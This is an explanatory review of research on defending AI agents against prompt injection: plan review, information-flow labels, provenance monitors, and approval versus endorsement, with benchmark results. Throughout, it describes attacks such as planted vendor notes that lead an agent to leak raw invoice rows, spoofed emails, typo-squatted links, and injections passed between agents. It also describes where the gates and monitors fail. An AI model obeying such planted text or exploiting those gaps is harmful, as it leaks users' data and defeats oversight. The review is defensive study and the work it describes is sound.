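*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this directly. In a simulated environment, 248 people used an AI agent to complete six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its individual actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

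In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in all four groups, so the chance to edit plans made no overall difference to calibration.

The average is so close to half because people trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 81% and 97% of participants gave the right answer on each good plan, but only 3% to 21% on each flawed one. He et al. suspect that the plans looked too plausible. All of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

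Letting participants edit the plan helped with one flaw. A plan for two currency exchanges had put both into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing raised the success rate on this task from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But participants also spoiled correct plans. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan and the agent then worked alone.

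Across all tasks, the success rates were too close to show a clear advantage for any group:

| What participants could change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| The plan only | 47% |
| Individual actions only | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

For one task, however, reviewing actions made a large difference. The agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this in the plan, because the agent didn't choose an itinerary until it carried the plan out. When participants could correct individual actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

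The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by 2026 standards, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that people trust a tidy plan may still apply, but the participants were online workers who earned a bonus of only five pence for a good plan or a correct result. People with more money at stake might read more carefully.

### When the data changes the plan

As the trip to Japan shows, someone who approves a plan before the agent has read the data can't know how the agent will respond to that data. In the invoice task, the user might approve a faultless plan, and the agent might then read the vendor's note and copy the raw rows. Magentic-UI would ask for a new approval if its lead agent decided the plan had to change. But if the agent treated copying the rows as part of "prepare the report", it would continue under the old approval.

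*Trident* (2026), which presents a security system for agents, explains that requests differ in how much they leave to outside data. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to outside data. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look. For a request like this last one, *Trident* argues that no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wrote.

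### Fixing the plan in advance

One approach is to prevent the data from changing the plan. In a system called CaMeL, a language model writes a complete program from the user's request before it reads any outside data. A second model reads the data and returns values, such as the amount on an invoice, and ordinary software inserts these values into the program. The second model can't add steps, so whatever the vendor's note contained, it couldn't make the program read another file or send a second email.

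The protection is weaker for the content of the email. If the program adds up the amounts and sends only the sum, the note has little influence. But if the program asks the second model to "write a report from the notes and invoices" and emails the result, raw rows could end up in the report. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a fixed plan controls which actions can run and under what conditions, but doesn't protect the data passing through them.

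This approach suits tasks that a program can describe beforehand. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) applies it to websites with a system called Baya. In 616 of 627 runs (98.2%), no website content reached a language model while the program was running. In the other 11, the program had fixed the available operations before a model read the content.

Tasks on a computer screen are harder to plan because the planner can't know what the screen will show. Foerster and colleagues have the planner write branches for different possibilities, such as closing a cookie banner if one appears. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

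Those plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on a simpler benchmark. Few people would read that much code before approving a task. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps for Magentic-UI because programs, though more flexible, are harder for users to understand. A plan detailed enough to cover what the agent might find may therefore be too long for a person to review.

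Task completion suffers most when what needs doing depends on the data. *Trident* includes a benchmark of 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on the content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs, although no attack succeeded against it. In 574 runs, it refused an action that contained nothing from the attacker because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the second model failed to extract the information.

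This is close to a worst case, since the benchmark's designers chose tasks that a fixed plan can't easily handle. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark where 20 of 97 tasks depend on data in this way, CaMeL completed 42% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 82.5% for an undefended agent using the same model.

Stricter rules about data can also block useful work. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans first and can then check whether each argument comes from a trusted source. The checks stopped the four attacks that still succeeded without them, but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

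*Trident* proposes a compromise in which the planner can revise its plan after another model has read the data. The planner never receives the untrusted text, but it can send queries that have a limited set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. The software can cap how much information reaches the planner through these answers. If an action goes beyond what the task's policy allows, the user may have to approve the exact call.

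On the same benchmark, this system completed between 54% and 74% of runs under attack, depending on the model, with about one approval request per run. If users approved every request, between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded. If they rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attacks succeeded.

Most of the attacks that could succeed were in tasks where the content determined which actions to take, because the attacker's action looked like another action the user wanted. *Trident* leaves that decision to the user, and its approval request shows every argument and labels whether its value came from a trusted source.

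## How can provenance carry what happened earlier to the gate?

*Trident*'s approval requests can mark a value as trusted or untrusted only because the software has tracked that value since it entered the workflow. A gate on the sending tool could use the same kind of record to treat a report.csv built from totals differently from one built from raw rows, even when the two requests look identical on screen.

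### Where the idea comes from

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) assigns each piece of data a security class and arranges the classes in a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class at least as restrictive as both. Information may move only to an equally or more restrictive class, so a program can't copy a secret into a public file.

To explain the results of database queries, Buneman, Khanna and Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance in *Why and Where* (2001). Where-provenance is the place a value came from, and why-provenance is the set of rows that account for its being in the result. Suppose a query lists vendors with overdue invoices, and Acme is on the list. The where-provenance of the name is a cell in the vendor table. Its why-provenance includes Acme's row in that table and the overdue invoice, although no text from the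 invoice appears in the list.

PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, covers who or what produced something, and how. It describes entities such as files, activities such as running a script, the agents responsible (people, organisations or software), and the relations among them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to review 71 works, most of them on AI agents. They stress that a record of what influenced an action doesn't show that the action was justified. For example, a false entry in an AI agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

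### How labels combine

A label is a mark on data, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", that passes to anything a system derives from that data. Information-flow control tracks labels through a system and blocks actions whose labels break a stated policy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues worked out how to do this for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) and built a system called FIDES.

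They use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system derives *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* gets the join of their labels:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two lists of readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read *x*, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read *y*, only Ben and Carla may read *z*.

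In the invoice task, suppose the raw rows come from the company's own accounts database, which it trusts, and only the user and the finance team may read them. The labels would be:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Raw invoice rows | Trusted | User, finance team |
| Vendor's note | Untrusted | User, finance team, vendor |
| report.csv, written after the agent read all of these | Untrusted | User, finance team |

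Software can't determine which words a language model drew on when it wrote something. FIDES therefore treats all the text the model has received so far (its context) as an input to whatever it produces next. Once the agent has read the note, report.csv is untrusted whether or not the agent obeyed the note. The auditor isn't one of the file's permitted readers because the auditor was never allowed to read the raw rows.

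### What the two policies allow at the send

Costa and colleagues define two policies for a gate to apply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls them trusted action and permitted flow.

The trusted action policy permits a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and any arguments that need to be trusted are trusted. The permitted flow policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. For tools that mainly send information, such as email, both groups of researchers permit a call if it satisfies either policy.

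Here is what each would do in four versions of the invoice task:

| What happened before the send | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Outcome if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read the note and attached raw rows | Refuses | Refuses | Blocked |
| The agent never read the note and attached totals | Allows | Refuses | Sent |
| The agent never read the note and attached raw rows by mistake | Allows | Refuses | Sent |
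| The agent read the note and attached a price list that the auditor may read | Refuses | Allows | Sent |

The gate blocks the attack without anyone opening the file, but it lets the honest mistake through. Costa and colleagues accept either policy because, if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, they can assume it meant to send the data. That assumption works against attackers but fails when the agent has misunderstood the user, a mistake they acknowledge models make even when all their data is trusted.

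Requiring both policies would stop the mistake, but it would also keep the totals from reaching the auditor. The totals come from the raw rows, so they inherit the same readers, who don't include the auditor. Somebody has to decide that a sum is less sensitive than the rows behind it. A company could, for instance, have ordinary code compute the totals and include the auditor among the readers of its output. Permitted flow would then let the auditor receive the totals but not the raw rows, as the user wanted.

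Relaxing a confidentiality label like this is called declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of their agent because whether releasing private data is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They prefer to ask a person about the particular call.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner

If reading one vendor's note makes the whole context untrusted, an agent that reads its mail in the morning may be unable to send anything for the rest of the day. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by keeping the note's text from the model that plans the work.

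FIDES compares the label of each tool result with the label of the context. If adding the result would make the context more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents and their label when it makes the call. To get a summary, the planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in another labelled variable.

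Sometimes the planner can't choose its next step without knowing what the text says. FIDES lets it open the variable holding the text, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the gate may block later actions. CaMeL's planner can't do this because it writes its program before any outside data arrives. CaMeL's software still tracks where each value came from and checks policies before every tool call, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes.

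FIDES also lets its planner ask questions with a limited set of answers, as *Trident* does. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain a set of instructions, so a company's policy could let the agent act on it.

A planted instruction could still distort the content of a message, as it could with a fixed plan. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside documents.

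Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks, using OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messaging | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

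In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against any agent with checks, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Using variables recovered much of the work lost to the checks in three of the four areas. In the fourth, travel, the ordinary agent lost little because few tasks broke the policies.

Many of the banking failures were intentional, because a typical task asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES can't let an untrusted file determine where money goes. Others happened because the model mixed up variable names or opened variables it didn't need. These should become rarer as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL tended to reduce performance less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest ones.

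Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. A protected agent gets no credit for a task if the gate blocks one of its calls, while an unprotected agent can make any call. Companies already have people approve many of an agent's actions, so a blocked call could go to a person instead. On this view, the gate's main benefit is that it reduces the number of approvals people have to give, because a call that satisfies the policy needs no reviewer.

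### Labels on web pages

Information-flow control is harder to apply in a web browser. An email tool can label a message by its sender, but a single shopping page may mix the shop's own text with customer reviews and the user's saved card number. Browser tools are also less specific, since a click might open a link or delete an account.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) has website operators label the parts of their pages. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and the software treats everything from other sites as untrusted. As in FIDES, the agent receives a variable in place of any text that would make its context more restrictive. If the vendor's note were on an accounting site that labelled it correctly, the agent would receive a variable name instead of the note.

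SPIDES assumes that the user may be logged in to any trusted site, so a click or form submission there has to satisfy the trusted action policy. Typing into a form without submitting it can satisfy either policy. If a call doesn't meet its policy requirement, the user has to approve it.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites built for the purpose, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For most of the attacks, they assumed the worst case by replacing the main model's choice of action with the attacker's once the attacker's instructions reached the model. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of five 2026 models. Between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves from one site to another. Many of those attacks didn't need to move data between sites.

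With SPIDES, the models completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's completion rate fell the most compared with running unprotected, from about 88% to 77%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from about 58% to 67% because SPIDES kept the model from seeing passwords and phishing messages that had caused its provider's safety filters to block some tasks.

The perfect security score depends partly on human review. Agents asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the tests assumed that the user always recognised which requests an attacker had influenced. A reviewer who approved nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do, would presumably let some attacks through.

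SPIDES also depends on the labels. On a trusted site, any unlabeled part of a page counts as trusted and public, so if an operator forgot to label the vendors' notes, any vendor could use them to instruct the agent. Labels that are too strict cause refusals. And because SPIDES lists readers as websites rather than individual people, it may miss a leak from one person to another on the same site.

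### A monitor that follows a file's history

A file's label is the same whether the agent added up the rows or copied them, unless someone has written a rule to distinguish the two. Hossain and colleagues, who give this invoice example, built a monitor that keeps more of the history. It records the calls the agent makes, with their arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. It uses these events to build a graph showing which files the agent derived from others, where it copied them and who gained access.

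The rule for new files resembles the join. If the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the file's recorded ancestry 𝓛(*z*′) includes the ancestry of every input:

𝓛(*z*′) ⊇ 𝓛(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ 𝓛(*z*ₖ).

Some of those inputs may have contributed nothing, but the monitor keeps them so it doesn't silently lose a sensitive one. When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with what the user allowed. For report.csv, it would compare how the agent built the file with "summary totals only". It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

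To test the monitor, Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 pairs of tasks in email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each pair had a malicious and a harmless version. They used 12 pairs for development and kept 24 for the test, 16 with cumulative violations and 8 with local ones.

They first ran the monitor on 120 scripted requests that broke the rules and 120 that followed them. It detected 38 of 40 local violations (95%) and 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86%). Of the other 13 violations, it returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among the requests that followed the rules, it raised false alerts on 5 and returned "unknown" for 2.

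Next they had two agents carry out the tasks, with and without a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. No person was involved. The gate cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs (100 instead of 104, and 106 instead of 110).

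Removing parts of the monitor made it clear which ones mattered. The right-hand column is for the first agent, which caused 52 unauthorised effects with no gate at all:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | Malicious runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 6 of 120 |
| Without the links between files | 48 of 80 | 18 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 27 of 120 |
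| Without the accumulated state | 16 of 80 | 31 of 120 |

Without links between files, the monitor still detected 60% of the cumulative violations, so knowing that certain things had happened earlier was often enough. Without the accumulated state, it detected only 20%. A monitor that checked only for generally sensitive actions, and not for the user's own restriction, missed most of the violations and raised 15 false alerts instead of 5.

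Both agents ran on small models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which are far weaker than the agents companies use in late 2026. A stronger agent might be misled by fewer planted notes, but it could also produce longer chains of files that are harder to follow. The 80 cumulative cases were five variants each of 16 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 80 independent cases would. When Hossain and colleagues adapted attacks to the monitor, detection fell to 60 of 80.

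### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get more restrictive unless someone intervenes. Suppose 5% of the items an agent reads directly are untrusted, and that they turn up independently. The chance that its context is still trusted after *n* items is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after 10 items and 13% after 40. The lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way, until perhaps only the user may see anything the agent writes.

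This is why the ordinary agent completed only 17% of Slack tasks with the checks on. The gate correctly flagged the agent's messages as possibly influenced by untrusted text, but this applied to nearly all of them, including the ones the user wanted.

Variables only postpone the problem. In the SPIDES tests, agents opened between 1.1 and 2.7 hidden values per task on average, depending on the model, and each time they risked losing permission for later actions. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, in which software estimates which inputs influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those alone, so the new answer needs to carry only their labels. A person can also endorse a document, treating it as trusted from then on, but this puts the burden back on a reviewer.

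### Paraphrase, and influence that leaves no text

Marking everything as untrusted is safe, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the one document that mattered. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines the record of a finished run and tries to trace each sensitive action back to the outside material that influenced it.

Provenance is hard to track through a workflow because models rewrite what they read. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a web page contains a confidential patient note and an instruction for the agent to include it in a memo in "polished analyst language". The memo describes the patient's cancer treatment without repeating the note's wording, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

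NeuroTaint runs up to four comparisons, starting with the one that takes the least compute. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning. Finally, it compares the action with short passages of the source one at a time, in case a single paragraph of a long document influenced it.

Even matching by meaning fails when outside text changes what the agent does but none of that text ends up in the result, as in the invoice case. Every row in report.csv comes from the accounts database, and the vendor's note isn't in the file. In the database researchers' terms, the note belongs to the file's why-provenance but not to its where-provenance.

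For such cases, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the history, one with the suspect source and one with neutral text in its place. The model predicts whether the agent would still have taken the action in the second version. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence. It doesn't run the agent again to test the prediction.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an outside source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms.

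| What gave the flow away | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| One passage in a longer document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| A changed decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

In Cai and colleagues' comparison, FIDES did no better than chance, flagging 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one. The test is a harsh measure of FIDES because the system was designed to block risky actions. It counted any path from an outside source to a sensitive tool as a flow, which is overcautious for an investigator but may be sensible at a gate. It also flagged nothing on 4 of the 20 software frameworks in the test, possibly because of how it was connected to them.

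Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text that had changed a lot, often through several rewrites. Most of its false alarms occurred when the agent's output was on the same subject as the source, or when the model could have produced the information without the source.

NeuroTaint runs after the action, so in these tests it would have helped the auditor explain the leak but would not have prevented it. The analysis added only about a quarter of a second on average, which suggests that a version could run before the send. But Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as found if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs, whereas a gate has to decide from a single run.

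They also had a second model decide whether each of the 203 flagged scenarios was unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, this step removed all the false alarms and kept 179 of the 200 real flows. The same division of work might help a human reviewer, but they didn't test that.

Some influence escapes both approaches. Suppose the user tells the agent to email the auditor only if an invoice is overdue. Even a blank email would then reveal that an invoice is overdue. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks. They say a system that ruled them out would essentially have to forbid any action with publicly visible effects after the agent had used confidential data.

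### When part of the record is missing

Provenance can't cover steps that nobody recorded. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some events from their monitor, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. The gate still limited unauthorised effects to 8 of 120 malicious runs because it blocked whatever the monitor couldn't assess, but only 76.7% of harmless runs were completed, far fewer than before. They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is missing.

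Provenance can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and found that a planted instruction could still get through. One agent correctly treated the text as untrusted data but included it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it trusted the text. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately and pass the labels along with the data.

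*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also carries labels from agent to agent, and holds back irreversible actions until the software has checked the whole path. Across four benchmarks, this lowered the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% when unprotected. A language model assigns many of the labels and the software then applies fixed rules, so a label the model fails to assign is missing from every later step. Disguising the harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques raised the attack success rate to between 19% and 32%.

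A complete record is of little use if an attacker can change it. Hossain and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with their event recorder, and Wang and colleagues found reports of protection against tampering for few of the systems they reviewed. An attacker who could edit the history of report.csv could make the raw rows look like totals, and the gate would let them through.

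## Should a person approve the data or each action?

When labels show that untrusted data could influence a consequential action, a gate can stop the action for a person to review. The person can then approve the action or endorse the data. An approval lets that one action through and leaves every label unchanged. An endorsement changes the label on a piece of untrusted data, so the agent may treat it as trusted from then on.

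Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that lists ten jobs. The email is labeled untrusted, and each job requires a tool that the agent may use only in a trusted context. If the user endorses the email when the agent opens it, the agent can do all ten jobs after one interruption. If the agent opens it without an endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls one by one.

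Some tasks need neither kind of approval. In one test run, a user asked an agent for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The agent had to read calendar entries and an email that outsiders could have written, but it only had to report back to the user, so it opened them without an endorsement and finished without interruptions.

### Counting the interruptions

The agent in that run was PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES. The planning model in FIDES has no information about the gate's policies, so it can trigger them unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA's model receives the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before it opens a variable that hides untrusted text, it has to write down why the text is needed and which tools it will probably call afterwards. It then either requests the user's endorsement or opens the variable without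 one.

Two measures compare such agents. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times a person has to step in on the tasks that the agent completes. TCR@*k*, the task completion rate at *k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions. If the agent attempts *n* tasks and needs *v*ᵢ interventions on task *i*, then

load = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over the completed tasks, and

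TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Suppose an agent completes three tasks with 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails a fourth after 6. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%. The six interventions on the failed task don't count, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would soon give up on an agent that was making no progress. An agent can therefore also get a low load by failing the tasks that need the most help.

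In these AgentDojo results, the ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The other two ask only when a call breaks a policy, though PRUDENTIA can also request an endorsement.

| Model | Load, ordinary agent | Load, FIDES | Load, PRUDENTIA | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
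| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline claims are that PRUDENTIA cuts the load by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES and completes up to 9% more tasks with no intervention. The first figure comes from o4-mini and the second, which is in percentage points, from o3-mini. GPT-5 gained considerably more on both measures. GPT-4o did worse on both with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES, although FIDES's load was very low partly because it completed only 56% of the tasks, compared with 61% for PRUDENTIA. The method seems to depend on how well the model can plan around the policies, so current models may benefit more than these did.

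Endorsement accounts for only part of the improvement. On tasks where the agent has to act on the content of the data, the choice between endorsement and later approval helped cut the load by a factor of up to 2.5. On other tasks, PRUDENTIA did better mainly because it didn't open variables unnecessarily.

PRUDENTIA also needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, while the ordinary agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 per task. Attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never against PRUDENTIA. But every legitimate task was to comment on a post or react to it, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text, so there was nothing to endorse. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES achieves similar results.

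### What a wrong answer costs

Both measures come from runs without attacks, on the assumption that the person is right to approve each request. A user who clicked "yes" to everything would produce the same load and the same TCR@*k* as a careful one. The measures count interruptions and don't measure how much harm a reviewer would catch. For the security results, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person would stop any action an attacker had caused.

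Suppose a poisoned email leads to three harmful actions, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the problem at each decision. If the reviewer decides once whether to endorse the email, there is a 20% chance that all three actions go ahead. If the reviewer decides on each action separately, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one goes ahead but less than a 1% chance that all three do. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.6 either way.

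In practice, reviewers probably miss harm at different rates when they approve data and when they approve actions. Someone who endorses an email has to judge it before knowing everything the agent will do with it. Someone who approves a tool call can see what the agent is about to do, but may be on their tenth prompt and no longer reading closely. Which problem matters more needs to be tested with real reviewers, and the PRUDENTIA tests used a simulated one.

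A wrong endorsement can also cause harm that has little to do with the text the person endorsed. Suppose the agent in the invoice task asks the user to endorse the vendor's note, and the user skims it and agrees. The context stays trusted, so the agent's request to send report.csv satisfies the trusted action policy, and the agent sends the raw rows to the auditor without asking the user again.

Protection against untrusted data can be kept separate from protection of secrets. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which endorsement is an explicit instruction that an auditor can find, and proves that endorsing data leaves the language's guarantee about secrets intact. A company could get some of this benefit by requiring permitted flow for sensitive files even when the context is trusted, though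 the gate would then stop more harmless messages.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification, the equivalent of endorsement for confidential data, out of their agent PRUDENTIA. If a user declassified the raw rows so that an outside accountant could read them this week, that approval would also apply to every later call, whatever its purpose. The same objection applies to some extent to endorsement, since a user may trust a colleague's email as a list of chores without wanting it to determine where a payment goes.

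### One approval for several effects

A person can also approve several changes at once without endorsing the data behind them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) does this for the shell, the text interface through which an agent runs commands on a computer. It keeps a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then checks them against the labels. If any change breaks a policy, the user accepts or rejects all the changes together, because applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.

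The changed files keep the labels they inherited from the command's inputs. Approving ten changes therefore doesn't give the agent permission for an eleventh in its next command. FLOWSH handles network requests differently because nobody can take back information that a server has received. It blocks the request, and the agent can ask for permission to try again, which lasts for one command.

On 17 everyday office and software tasks, each attempted three times, FLOWSH made 52 approval requests over 45 completed runs. An agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that in this case allowed nearly everything, made 328 over 49 completed runs because it had to ask about every call that the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe.

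Kim and colleagues also counted requests under attack, which are a better measure of a reviewer's work than counts from harmless runs. They gave a simulated attacker full control of the model's output after the model read the planted text. In 39 of 45 runs, the first request the reviewer received was about the attack. The reviewer was again simulated and never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unverified whether the extra information about labels and effects helps real people decide.

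### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

An attacker can try to influence the person who endorses the data, for instance by writing in the vendor's note that the finance team has already checked it.

The principle for preventing this comes from research on releasing secrets. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the rule that an attacker must not control what a system releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) explains the rule with a short program that copies a secret *z* into a public variable *y* if *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases the secret, and an attacker who can replace *z* with another secret controls what it releases.

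If the attacker can change neither, then interfering with the program reveals no more than watching it. This makes the program much easier to review, because the reviewer needs to consider only what it releases when nobody attacks it. But Myers and colleagues found the rule too strict for many useful systems. A password check, for example, has to let a stranger's guess affect its answer. They added a controlled exception called endorsement, in which the programmer explicitly marks a piece of untrusted data that the program may treat as trusted.

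Robust endorsement requires that the untrusted value not influence the standard it has to meet or how somebody checks it. A user who reads the vendor's note and decides it seems genuine doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker may have written everything the user is judging. A second language model that reads the note has the same problem. An employee who phones the vendor using a number from the company's own records comes much closer to meeting it.

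*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) adds another condition, called transparent endorsement, which says that a system shouldn't endorse information that its supplier couldn't have read. Without this condition, a bidder in a sealed auction might submit a bid derived from a rival's secret bid without seeing the amount.

### Endorsing values automatically

If the check must not depend on the untrusted text, software can sometimes do it without a person. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents an agent that works this way, SA-CUA, which operates a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The software blacks out the untrusted parts of each screenshot before the planning model receives it. A quarantined model reads the full screen but can return only values of a specified type, such as an email address or the name of a software package.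 The planner can't read these values or use them in consequential actions until the software endorses them.

A component that hasn't seen the value on the screen first works out what it should be, using only trusted sources such as the user's instruction, the planner's general knowledge, a contact list or an approved website. Ordinary code then compares the two values and endorses the one from the screen if they match. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a different value through, provided the trusted source is right.

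In one test, the user asked the agent to install a plugin from a link in a Reddit thread. The link misspelled the developer's name, "tpope", as "tpepe". The link didn't match the planner's knowledge of the plugin, and a GitHub search confirmed the planner's version, so the agent installed the genuine plugin. In another test, someone emailed from an address resembling a colleague's to request a confidential sales report. The agent took the colleague's real address from the contact list and replied to the colleague's genuine message instead.

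Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with a computer-use version of CaMeL adapted from the one by Foerster and colleagues. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner:

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on or react to a post (42 tasks) | 7.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
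| Harmful step presented as part of the task (65) | 38.5% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| False value in place of the right one (78) | 38.5% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| Desktop tasks, no attack (36) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Website tasks, no attack (99) | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or the CaMeL version. SA-CUA completed far more tasks than the CaMeL version in every set, but it completed only about half of the website tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nearly all of them. SA-CUA's planner used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent, and cost about four times as much when repeated text was reused.

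The tests were fairly favourable to automatic endorsement. Seip and colleagues developed the checks using these kinds of attack tasks, and designed the false-value tasks so that a trusted source always had the right value. When an instruction was too vague to check anything against, the test replaced it with a more specific one.

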